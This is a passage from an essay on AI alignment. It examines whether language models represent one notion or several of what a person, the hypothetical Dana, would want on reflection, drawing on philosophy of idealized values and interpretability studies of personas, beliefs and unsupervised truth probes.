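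For a language model this reply is fairly convincing, because human minds are a large part of what it has to predict. Kwon's probes, for instance, detected representations of wishes that the senders had only implied. But if a concept's boundaries depend on someone's internals, the model also has to keep track of whose. One participant in the discussion offered "marriage" as a concept that doesn't depend on the thinker. Another objected that after an annulment, a Catholic priest may say two people were never married when most of their friends would say they were. A model trained on writing by both the priest and the friends would do best to learn both boundaries. It could likewise learn several notions of reflective endorsement, each with a different standpoint.

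A long exchange in the same thread concerned an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. While an overseer is in the room, this AI can predict their approval without any concept of a person. Once the overseer leaves, whether they would approve is a hypothetical question, and the answer depends on how the AI's strange internal variables extend to the new situation. A critic replied that someone could always be present. That may work for ordinary approval, but it fails for deep reflective endorsement, because the person who has finished reflecting is never present.

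Byrnes doubts extrapolated volition because of how people store the idea. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, he says that his method needs an atomic concept, a single chunk of the system's world-model. Somebody had suggested that the AI should increase the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes thought this sounded great but was a complicated thought with several steps, so there might be no single thing for the developers to select. "What Dana would want if she knew everything relevant and had reflected for many years" has the same problem, while "she'll regret it" is much more likely to be a single chunk.

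His model scores a thought by averaging over its parts, so a composite thought becomes attractive when its parts do. An AI that, like him, associated extrapolated volition with philosophical blog posts might come to like discussing the idea without doing much to bring it about.

A language model trained on hundreds of essays on extrapolated volition may well have a compact representation of the term, but that representation might only help it write another essay, not recognise a future that matches the term. If Byrnes is right that only atomic concepts will work, the notion that stands out will be one that people have already compressed into an everyday idea, such as regret or hindsight, and those ideas are mostly shallow.

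### Do different models learn the same concepts?

If reflective endorsement were a natural abstraction, separately trained models should arrive at similar versions of it. Some general evidence suggests that models have human-like concepts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written essays on alignment, argues that training on human text plausibly gives models concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early in their development. He notes that researchers often find internal features that humans can understand, but warns of serious selection effects in this evidence.

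Features can also look simpler than they are. In the thread under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a researcher who extracts features from OpenAI's models described a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop". It did not respond to most uses of the word and turned out to track phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". Someone who found a feature for "on reflection" could likewise mistake one narrow use of the phrase for the whole concept.

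In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, because they all reflect the same world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

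Other recent work suggests that the convergence is weaker than it seemed. Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs are most similar to a given input, but not about how far apart those inputs are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) criticises the hypothesis more generally, arguing that it is about a very strong kind of agreement while the evidence for it concerns a much weaker kind.

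Whether one notion stands out depends on its distance from its neighbours, which can differ between models even when the neighbours are the same. In two models, "on reflection" might be near "in hindsight" and "if she had known". The three could be almost identical in one model and far enough apart in the other for a pointing method to distinguish them easily.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were similar mostly in how they processed inputs, before they reached a decision. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones, with random weights, scored 0.864, so much of the similarity probably comes from a shared design. Working out what Dana would want after years of thought takes several steps of inference, which is where convergence seems weakest.

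The studies of values are more encouraging at first. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models 3,000 real-world dilemmas and scored the values behind their decisions. The scores of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, while the 47 human participants differed substantially from one another. The models' average also correlated with the human average at 0.99. If this pattern extended to reflective endorsement, the dominant notion might reflect an average person's standpoint, which would not necessarily suit Dana or anyone else in particular. The values that models said they held matched their decisions only loosely, as did the humans', which fits the prediction that professed values and the values behind choices are separate.

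*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measured how training a model on one value changes its tendency towards many others, and found that values with similar internal representations tend to change together. It presents this as preliminary evidence that different models share a value space. The result supports Wentworth's view that models organise what people care about in similar ways. But several models could share a value space and each still contain the same half-dozen notions of reflective endorsement, so convergence between models doesn't show that each contains only one.

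*Value Entanglement* (2026) found that some language models conflate moral, grammatical and economic goodness in their internal representations, though people distinguish these easily. This counts against the discreteness claim, at least for those models. If a model represents a well-written sentence and a kind act partly along the same direction, its representations of what Dana would want after a week and after ten years may overlap far more.

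If one notion stood out, models should also apply it consistently across languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral values emphasised in a dilemma affect models' judgments differently across languages. Poor translation doesn't explain this, because some of the dilemmas came with judgments from native speakers of each language, and the models' decisions were only loosely and inconsistently related to those speakers' values. The models could have one underlying notion and apply it badly in some languages, or they could have picked up somewhat different notions from the writing in each.

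## The view that there are many ideal selves and none is privileged

The table of verdicts about Dana has one answer in every row. This is correct only if there is a fact about what she would choose once the depth, the information condition and the standpoint are fixed. Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt this when the reflection is deep or the information complete. If they are right, a model could have one clear notion of reflective endorsement that still gives no single answer to many questions about one person.

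### Comparing whole lives

Full-information accounts like Railton's rely on a self who fully grasps the lives open to the person. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called this approach "unworkable" because no single perspective can hold and compare all those lives.

Suppose Dana could remain a violinist in her church, or lose her faith and become a war reporter. Her idealized self might read a perfect description of each life, but some experiences teach things that no description can, and losing one's faith may be one of them. If she instead lived both lives in turn and remembered everything, the second would not be the life she was trying to judge, because praying is a different experience for someone who remembers decades of believing that nobody listens. Or she might live each life with no memory of the other and recover all the memories afterwards. She would then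 have accurate experience of both, but also two conflicting sets of opinions, because the violinist and the reporter would each have dismissed the other's life as empty or wasted. She would need values to weigh these opinions, and the account doesn't settle whose values to use.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that personality is also a problem for full-information accounts of the good. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates this with two choices. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change your tastes, but choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others over one of resolute obtuseness does, because you are choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who fully appreciated both would have to be so changeable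 that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that this adviser is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. A mind much larger than a human one might know both lives in detail without living either, and Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that an adviser can judge a life without adopting its point of view. But a larger mind would still need some basis for ranking the lives. The natural basis is Dana's own values, but the two lives develop those values in opposite directions.

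Sobel has since become more hopeful. In a review of *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel's 2016 collection of essays, Bramble describes two solutions that Sobel now finds tempting. One is to compare possible lives two at a time, so that nobody has to hold them all in mind. But the preferences may run in a circle, leaving no ranking and no best option. Dana might prefer being a violinist to being a reporter because of her faith, being a reporter to being a teacher because of the adventure, and being a teacher to being a violinist because her parents need the money.

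The other option is to score each life separately, say at 74%, by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has while living it. Bramble doubts that people's preferences about their own lives can be well informed if they know little about the alternatives. The score would also favour lives in which people learn to want very little. King (2019), in another review of *From Valuing to Value*, finds it frustrating that the book defends full-information idealization as well motivated but offers so little hope of specifying it.

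### Why obey the informed self?

Rosati also argued that even if a fully informed self could exist, the actual person might not care what it wanted. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what this more empathetic self wants.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, notes that this argument relies on motivational internalism, which here means the view that learning what your informed self wants for you must motivate you at least somewhat. Rosati herself wasn't sure how strong the argument was. She allowed that the informed self could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person seek a wider view.

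She also worried that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies by counting personal ideals among those motives. This helps someone with one settled ideal, but it helps Dana less if she admires both the saint and the fearless reporter.

Don Loeb argued in 1995 that no single full-information account respects both of the intuitions that make such accounts attractive, namely that people's good depends on what they care about and that they can be wrong about it. If Dana's idealized self knows only the science of Dana's own day, she is still recognizably Dana, but what is good for Dana then depends on when she was born, which Loeb found implausible. If the idealized self knows everything, she escapes Dana's errors but may no longer share her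 concerns.

### Greenie's ideal selves

These objections count against a single ideal self, but they don't show that a person has several. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that people do have several ideal selves, and that idealization can increase the number of reasonable options. Information removes some desires, such as the desire to drink a glass of petrol that looks like gin, but it also adds desires for things the person has never tried or even heard of.

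Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and good relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-tech investment banker in Brussels. She might also thrive as an eco-terrorist, with loyal comrades and an overwhelming sense of purpose. People who believe in objective values can rule out that last life because killing is wrong. Subjectivists, who think things are good for people because people favour them, can't rule it out if Greenie's informed desires support it.

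If one ideal self could take in all these lives and found them equally attractive, its advice would give Greenie no way to choose. If it couldn't, she has several ideal selves, each developed from her actual desires, and they disagree, so she still gets no single answer. The marine biologist and the conservationist would probably get along, but the terrorist would horrify the conservationist and despise her comfortable life.

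The second half of this dilemma is more convincing than the first. A slightly better pension in Brussels would break an exact tie, so Horne needs rough ties that survive small improvements. The second half needs only a person whose values can develop in more than one direction, and such people seem common. Shemmer describes a fully informed self who converts to a religion, although the information permits the conversion without requiring it. Another version of the same person could learn the same facts and not convert.

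Horne also doubts that an ideal self must keep all the person's desires. Greenie might accept worse health in exchange for richer experiences and great success in protecting the environment. If such trades are reasonable, she has even more ideal selves.

Perhaps some of these selves are more ideal than others, such as those with the simplest or most elegant values. Horne replies that elegance is either an outside value, which a subjectivist can't appeal to, or part of what makes a self ideal, in which case every ideal self already has it. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since one self might still be the most elegant, but nobody has shown that there is usually a single most elegant self.

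Preferring the self closest to the actual person may not identify a single ideal self, because the self that keeps the most of her values may not be the one that keeps her strongest or oldest values. Horne also sees no reason to give the person's starting point special weight, because the purpose of idealizing was to correct her mistakes. Horne proposes that the actual person should choose which ideal self to trust, so reflection doesn't settle the choice.

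### Choosing the procedure

Horne mostly takes the method of idealization for granted and finds that it has many results. Joe Carlsmith asks what could make one method the right one. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which is roughly this:

*X* is valuable relative to a person *A* if and only if, and because, *A* would favour *X* after going through an idealization procedure *P*.

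The definition doesn't specify *P*. A robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a fixed place in its code would hardly need a procedure, because anyone could read its values there. Humans have only a jumble of desires, beliefs and habits, which *P* is supposed to turn into coherent values. If the output of *P* is what makes something valuable, there is also no independent fact to check *P* against. By contrast, people can test a watch, to borrow an example from David Enoch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch.

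Defining the ideal self as the one who knows everything may not be enough to pick out *P*, because even complete knowledge doesn't tell people how to resolve a conflict between two things that they want for their own sake. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons that he can't explain to anyone smaller. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. He would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him, but that is weak evidence that galaxy Joe is right, since a novel might reliably turn its readers into egoists who would all agree with it afterwards. Railton's worry about the order in which someone learns the facts also applies here.

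The procedure for reflection could instead be based on the person's actual attitudes. Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" works this way. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. It is also unclear why their views on reflection should overrule their other values, or how anyone could correct those views if they were mistaken.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that the idealized person would choose, but this is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. Many bad procedures would also pass this test, since someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing. Carlsmith also finds that he can always add another check. When he imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, he wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred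 copies.

He concludes that ideal selves are at most candidate advisers. Deciding which of them to trust partly creates one's values, and no ideal self provides a standard independent of such choices. He accepts that many procedures might converge, but thinks that a man whose ideal self resembled Voldemort could still reject it. The case against a privileged procedure doesn't depend on this last claim, which is more controversial because convergence across every reasonable procedure would be strong evidence of what the man cared about.

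### Are the lives simply incomparable?

One reply is that disagreement among ideal selves is harmless. "Bald" has no exact boundary, and there are still bald people. Similarly, an account of someone's good doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. If *S* is the set of a person's ideal selves, the account could use these rules:

- Life *A* is better than life *B* if every self in *S* prefers *A*.
- The two lives are incomparable if some selves in *S* prefer *A* and others prefer *B*.

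Shemmer insists that a full-information account must give determinate verdicts, but sees no reason why it should single out one of several states that would all be good for the person. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, whatever else those selves disagreed about.

The strength of the reply depends on which ideal selves belong to *S*. If Greenie's set includes the eco-terrorist, her ideal selves don't unanimously oppose bombing power stations. Requiring only a large majority would mean counting ideal selves, and there is no obvious way to do that. If selves with only trivial differences count separately, many nearly identical eco-terrorists could outvote one marine biologist.

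On this reply, some questions about what a person would want still have no single answer, but that is not a defect in the theory. A person facing two incomparable lives can simply pick one, although Horne finds it troubling to settle something so important as if by tossing a coin. An AI acting for her would also have to pick, and she might not know that it had.

### Asking for less reflection

Another reply is to keep idealization but make it less demanding. In a 1999 article defending the simple view that people's actual desires determine their good, Mark Murphy pointed out that Sobel and Rosati were attacking the requirement of full information, so a theory that required less information might escape their criticisms. Norlin had already suggested requiring everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. Rosati herself wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions",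 in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

This is a good answer to Sobel, because Dana can find out about the fault in the church building and think for a week without having to hold two lives in one mind. It also removes most of Rosati's worry about authority, because Dana is still recognisably herself at the end of the week.

Less demanding idealization is less successful against Horne and Carlsmith. Someone has to decide whether the person reflects for a week or a year, and which facts she learns. Wherever those choices change the verdict, there are again several notions of what she would want and no obvious reason to prefer one. Modest reflection may also leave existing conflicts unresolved. Horne mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, torn between being a dutiful son and joining the Resistance, and thinks that many ordinary choices resemble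 his. The young man might learn every available fact and still be torn. Less demanding idealization would therefore reduce the number of ideal selves, but not always to one. It would also miss goods that a person could appreciate only after living quite differently.

### When a perfect model has no single answer

If the fate of Dana's calling depends on what she reads, it is a case of what Yudkowsky calls spread. Suppose she keeps the calling if she reads Augustine before Hume, and loses it if she reads Hume before Augustine. Let *F* stand for all the facts about Dana, including how she would respond to each reading list, and let *N* be a notion of reflective endorsement that specifies many years of reflection but no reading list. Then:

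*N*(*F*) = {keep the calling, lose the calling}

A model that represented *F* perfectly would still get both answers, so more data about Dana wouldn't help. Developers could get a single answer by adding a reading order to *N*, but they would then be choosing between two more precise notions, and the facts about Dana give them no reason to prefer either.

A model that has learned an inaccurate picture of people has a different problem. Suppose Dana would keep her calling whatever she read, but the model predicts she would lose it, because its training data contained many stories of educated people drifting away from religion. Here there is a right answer that the model has missed, so better data or training could help.

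The two problems can look the same from outside. A model might put the chance that Dana keeps her calling at 50% because it is missing a fact that would settle the question, or because it has correctly worked out that half of the possible reading orders lead her to keep it and half don't. An AI that mistook the second situation for the first could keep asking Dana questions without getting any closer to an answer.

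If Dana's reflection really could go either way, a model that firmly predicts one result is either wrong about her or has learned a rule in training for choosing between her ideal selves. Developers might mistake its confidence for a good understanding of her.

A person could have many ideal selves, none of them privileged, even if one notion of what they would want on reflection stands out inside a model. "What Dana would want after years of reflection" could be a compact concept that is easy to find and still give two answers about her calling. A pointing method that located the concept perfectly would then leave two permitted actions, and the AI might choose between them based on something as minor as the wording of a prompt.

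## Whether one model holds several notions or one with adjustable parts

A model that understands "on reflection" in both a parent's letter and a philosophy paper might store separate notions, each learned from its own kind of text. Or it might have one general procedure for working out what a given person would want, with the depth of reflection, the information condition and the standpoint as inputs. If asked what Dana would want after a week of thought and then after twenty years, a model with one procedure would run it twice, changing only the depth.

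If the notions are separate, a pointing method that finds one of them has also fixed its conditions. If there is a single procedure, the method could find it and still have no definite target, because the procedure gives no verdict until its inputs are set. The formula from Kanwal and Tran, for example, needs a date. Developers who knew about the inputs could set them deliberately, even to combinations they had no examples of. If they didn't know, the model would fill them in from context or its defaults.

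### How many directions eight notions need

For the eight notions in Dana's case, let *d* be 0 for shallow reflection and 1 for deep, *i* be 0 for ordinary information and 1 for full, and *s* be 0 for the person's own standpoint and 1 for the community's. Let *r* be the model's average activation when someone asks about a given notion. In an additive structure:

*r*(*d*, *i*, *s*) = *b* + *d* · *u*<sub>depth</sub> + *i* · *u*<sub>info</sub> + *s* · *u*<sub>standpoint</sub>

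The base, *b*, is the activation for the least idealized notion, and each *u* is the change that one factor makes. Four vectors then describe all eight notions. A researcher who had measured the base and the three single changes could predict the other four activations.

The formula needs more vectors if the factors interact. For example, if extra information changes the activation differently when the reflection is deep, the formula needs another vector for that combination. In the worst case, it needs one for each of the three pairs of factors and one for all three together, bringing the total to 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 vectors, as many as storing every notion separately.

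Dana's verdicts require an interaction somewhere, because from her own standpoint either change alone makes her take the job and both together make her decline it again. No single direction *w* could read these verdicts from an additive representation, because the scores along *w* would have to satisfy:

*w · r*(0, 0, 0) + *w · r*(1, 1, 0) = *w · r*(1, 0, 0) + *w · r*(0, 1, 0)

If "take the job" means a score above some threshold, both scores on the left must be below it and both scores on the right must be above it, so the two sides can't be equal. A model could still answer correctly about Dana by representing the settings additively and combining them with the facts about her in a later, nonlinear step. Additive structure is therefore more likely in a model's representation of the question than in its representation of the answer.

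### One preference direction and seven characters

The most relevant evidence on standpoint comes from personas, the characters a model can adopt, each with its own pattern of preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether different personas in one model share a representation of what they prefer. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to score each of 6,000 tasks. A probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. It did better than a similar probe trained on a separate text encoder, which suggests that its predictions relied on more than the subject of the task.

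The team then gave Gemma six persona prompts, which describe a mathematician, a slacker, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross who enjoys suffering. The default Assistant, which has no persona prompt, is the seventh persona.

For all 42 ordered pairs of personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's own scores did. For example, the evil persona's scores correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, but the Assistant's probe, applied to activations from the evil persona, predicted the evil persona's scores at +0.243. If the probe tracked only what the Assistant would like, it should have done no better than the Assistant's own scores.

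Gilg and colleagues also paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a reply that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the reply. The harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. With the text encoder's probe, the gap went from −3.23 to −1.01, so the harmful versions still scored lower. In Qwen, the gap under the evil persona only shrank towards zero.

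The same direction also controlled Gemma's choices. The researchers added the vector while the model processed one task and subtracted it during the other. Averaged over the six prompted personas, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% at the strongest negative setting to 95% at the strongest positive one. Steering could even make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, so the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. On open-ended questions, positive steering raised the evil persona's rating for evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale.

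One direction can apparently represent something like "good by the active persona's standards". We would expect this if the model used a single procedure with an adjustable standpoint, set by the persona.

The sharing is only partial, though. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's scores. Among pairs of prompted personas, a probe's predictions were closer on average to the preferences of the persona that supplied its training data (0.67) than to those of the persona it was applied to (0.43). Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71. The personas seem to have something in common, but a probe trained on only one captures it poorly.

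Transfer also depended on how the persona got into the model. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the correlations fell to −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Fine-tuned characters in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, did show transfer. Steering moved Qwen's choices by only about 0.06, while the same method moved Gemma's by 0.94. The team suggests that smaller models may compress the preferences of different personas into a shared space, while larger ones keep them separate. If that is right, the Gemma results may not hold for the largest current models.

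Other directions are involved too. Directions at right angles to this one also predicted preferences, and deleting this one from Gemma left about 98 to 99% of choices unchanged.

The experiment also measured what the model chose while playing a character, whereas an AI advising Dana has to represent what Dana would approve of without playing her. In addition, none of the seven personas had done any reflecting.

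### Whose good, and whose belief?

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested more directly whether a model keeps track of whose experience was good. They built a steering vector from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states and applied it while a model read about visits to one of two places with meaningless names like "Zone K7". They then switched it off and asked the model to choose a place. The text was the same whichever way they steered, so only the stored activations differed. Five of the seven models clearly tended to choose the place they had read about under positive steering and avoid the one they had read about under negative steering.

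In one version the model was the visitor, and in another it was a woman called Maya. If the model recorded whose visit had gone well, steering Maya's visits should have affected its own choice less than steering its own visits did. In the three models tested this way, steering Maya's visits had 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times the effect of steering the model's own. When Maya and the model appeared in the same conversation, there was some sign that the model distinguished between their visits. Its own visits counted a little more towards its own choice, and Maya's counted a little more towards its prediction of hers. But the steering also changed its predictions about Sam, who had never visited either place.

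This is a problem for a pointing method that needs a standpoint. Developers who looked for "good for Dana" might find a representation of "good" that isn't tied to any particular person, and an AI that used it could expect Dana to like whatever seems generally appealing. However, the steering was artificial, and a text explaining why Maya enjoyed her visit might leave a clearer record of whose enjoyment it was.

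Models separate people's beliefs more clearly. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. They trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small open model. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. Many heads encoded what was really in the pitcher, but most carried no usable information about what Noor believed. A small group in the middle layers encoded both, and probes on these heads identified beliefs like Noor's with over 80% accuracy. Steering these representations raised the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

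*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism for answering such questions. The model tags each character, object and state by its order of appearance and links the three tags. When a question mentions Noor and the pitcher, the model uses their tags to look up the matching state. On this account, the model has no separate store for Noor's beliefs, because it uses a general procedure that takes the person as an input. Questions about what someone would want after reflection are harder, since the text may contain nothing to look up.

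### Paintings, memories and nested thoughts

A model also has to keep hypothetical situations apart from real ones. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions replaced the painting with beliefs, past times or hypotheticals. The researchers looked for a small set of directions that controlled which colour the model reported. They called this set a router because it selects the context from which the model reads the colour.

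A router trained on one kind of context also worked on the others. On a scale where 0 is a random set of directions and 1 is full control, transfer averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three small models. Adding a vector for the object to one for the context, such as cup plus painting, accounted for 92 to 95% of the variation in the activations. Four vectors could describe eight notions only if the model represented each notion as a similar sum.

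The pattern changed when one context was nested inside another, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue". Somewhat larger models reused the representation that stored the colour but formed a new router. The routers for Alice's past and present beliefs had no effect on each other's answers and were nearly at right angles. Steele and colleagues point out that their method isolates whatever distinguishes the two questions, so the new router might still contain separate parts for "past" and "belief".

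"What Dana would want if she knew everything relevant and had reflected for years" is also nested, since it puts a wish inside a hypothetical at a later time. If models treat it as they treat Alice's past beliefs, its parts will interact. When the researchers gave models a story that said what someone believed and what they *might* believe, the models often answered questions about the possible belief with the actual one. A model that made the same mistake with wishes would report Dana's present preference when asked what she might come to want.

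Models can fall back on a default when a question leaves an input unset. In a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared three kinds of question about a cup: what colour Anna thinks it is, what colour it really is, and a version that specified neither. The models used separate routers for belief and reality, and when the question specified neither, they gave the real colour 75 to 100% of the time. A model may have a similar default for "on reflection", perhaps the notion most common in its training text, but nobody has measured it.

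All these experiments used colours and other simple properties, mostly stated outright in the text. None of them tested values.

### From abstract values to particular cases

A general procedure would also have to connect an abstract idea of endorsement to particular dilemmas. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of connection for ten values, including curiosity, integrity and courage. They trained probes on abstract descriptions of each value and applied them to stories that didn't name the value, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. In all six open models, the probes responded most to the matching value, in stories and in the reasoning behind decisions. Steering along the probe directions changed the models' judgments of events and their choices between actions, but not their interpretations of the abstract descriptions.

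This is mildly encouraging, given Byrnes's concern that learning an idea from philosophical essays might not help anyone recognise a real example of it. But curiosity is an everyday idea with many examples, unlike fully informed reflection.

The probe results may also reflect vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) ran the kind of test that Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotions, but on averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context. These averages distinguished each emotion from the others with a score of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the stories' writer was told not to name the emotion. A probe for curiosity might respond to words like "hidden" and "deciphering" in the same way. The steering results in *BACH-V* are better evidence than the probe results because they show that the directions affect the model's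 decisions.

### Simulated briefings and debates

No published experiment appears to vary how long a person reflects, or what that person knows, and examine what changes inside the model. The closest studies vary information or discussion and record only the model's answers.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) varied the information given to models. They had five models answer survey questions as 526 real Americans (only 100 of them for three of the models), before and after reading balanced policy briefings. The real people's hostility towards the opposing party had fallen by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale after they took part in a 2019 event called America in One Room. In the simulations, hostility rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1 and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3. With the other three models it fell, but by five to seven times as much as it had among the real people.

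The comparison is imperfect because the real participants also discussed the issues with each other. A control condition provides stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles on subjects like chess and the history of pasta, simulated hostility fell by 0.75 in both models they tested. Much of the simulated change may therefore be unrelated to what the simulated person learned.

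*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing depth. The study put groups of six simulated Koreans through three rounds of debate on policy questions, using six models. With GPT-6-sol, the main model, 35 to 50% of the participants changed sides. But in five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when participants couldn't see what anyone else had said. Simulations based on 498 real respondents to a 2017 poll about two nuclear reactors also failed to reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how they changed.

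In most of the debates with GPT-6-sol, the final split also depended little on whether the group began on one side, on the other or evenly divided. If simulated reflection works the same way, enough of it could replace the person's values with the model's usual answer. A high setting for depth would then partly undo the setting for standpoint.

Neither study rules out a good internal representation. Kwon found models that represented a user's wishes more accurately than they acted on them, and the same could be true here.

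### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could test the two hypotheses by changing one factor at a time. They would write several hundred cases like Dana's, each with a different person and dilemma, and with enough stated facts to fix the verdict under all eight notions. Each dilemma would need at least three options, and each option should be correct equally often under every notion. The researchers would also word each condition in several ways, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a word like "years". After checking that the model usually gives the right verdicts, they would run three tests on people and dilemmas that they had kept out of the fitting:

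1. Estimate the base and the three directions from the four notions that need at most one change, then predict the activations for the other four. Compare the errors with those of a formula that allows interactions, and check that a text encoder doesn't show the same pattern.
2. Copy the setting for deep reflection from a prompt about one person into a prompt about another. If the model then gives the second person's own deep verdict, the researchers have moved a setting. If it gives the first person's verdict, they have only moved an answer. The extra options are necessary here because both of these verdicts must differ from the second person's shallow one.
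3. Ask what the person would want "on reflection" without any further detail, and see which notion best matches the answers.

If one depth direction works for new people, under both information conditions and from both standpoints, the model probably has a single procedure. If every combination needs its own directions, the model is better described as holding separate notions. A mixed result seems most likely, perhaps with a reusable standpoint but no clean separation between depth and information, which usually go together in real life. The researchers could also run the second test with the model playing each person instead of advising them, to see whether the result for personas extends to people the model only describes.

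If a story states how Dana's values would change, the model can find her deep verdict in the text without working out anything about reflection. If the story leaves this out, the task is more realistic but has no answer key. The first test would still be possible without an answer key, because it compares the model's activations with each other.

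## What probes and prompts select when several concepts fit

Developers without labelled examples of a concept might hope to find it by searching the model for something that obeys the concept's logical rules. For example, on reflection, Dana presumably wouldn't want both to take the job and to turn it down. The search could work if only one thing inside the model obeyed such rules. Researchers have tried to find truth this way. Nobody appears to have tried it with reflective endorsement, but the work on truth gives a fairly clear idea of what such a search selects when several concepts fit.

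### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method intended to recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false. The method starts from contrast pairs, each made of two texts that answer the same yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", one with "Yes" and the other with "No". One text in each pair is true and the other is false, and the method doesn't need labels showing which is which.

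They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two is the final word, so they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and did the same for "No". Most of what remains should be the difference between a true answer and a false one. A probe then converted each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the probability that the text is true. This gave *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub> for each question.

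Training looks for the probe that makes the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible across all the questions:

- Consistency loss: (*p*<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>))². This is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation.
- Confidence loss: min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)². This is zero when the probe rules out one of the two answers. Without it, a probe could avoid any penalty by giving 0.5 every time.

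Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy both conditions, and their early results were encouraging. Across five models and ten datasets, their method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When they put a series of wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their method's accuracy stayed above 80%.

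Truth was also easy to locate, sometimes from a single contrast pair. A much simpler method did almost as well, averaging 70.1%. It takes the direction along which the pairs differ most, the top principal component, and uses neither loss. This suggests that the two losses contributed little. Both methods probably worked mainly because the contrast pairs made truth the largest remaining difference between otherwise identical texts.

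### Why any yes-or-no feature passes

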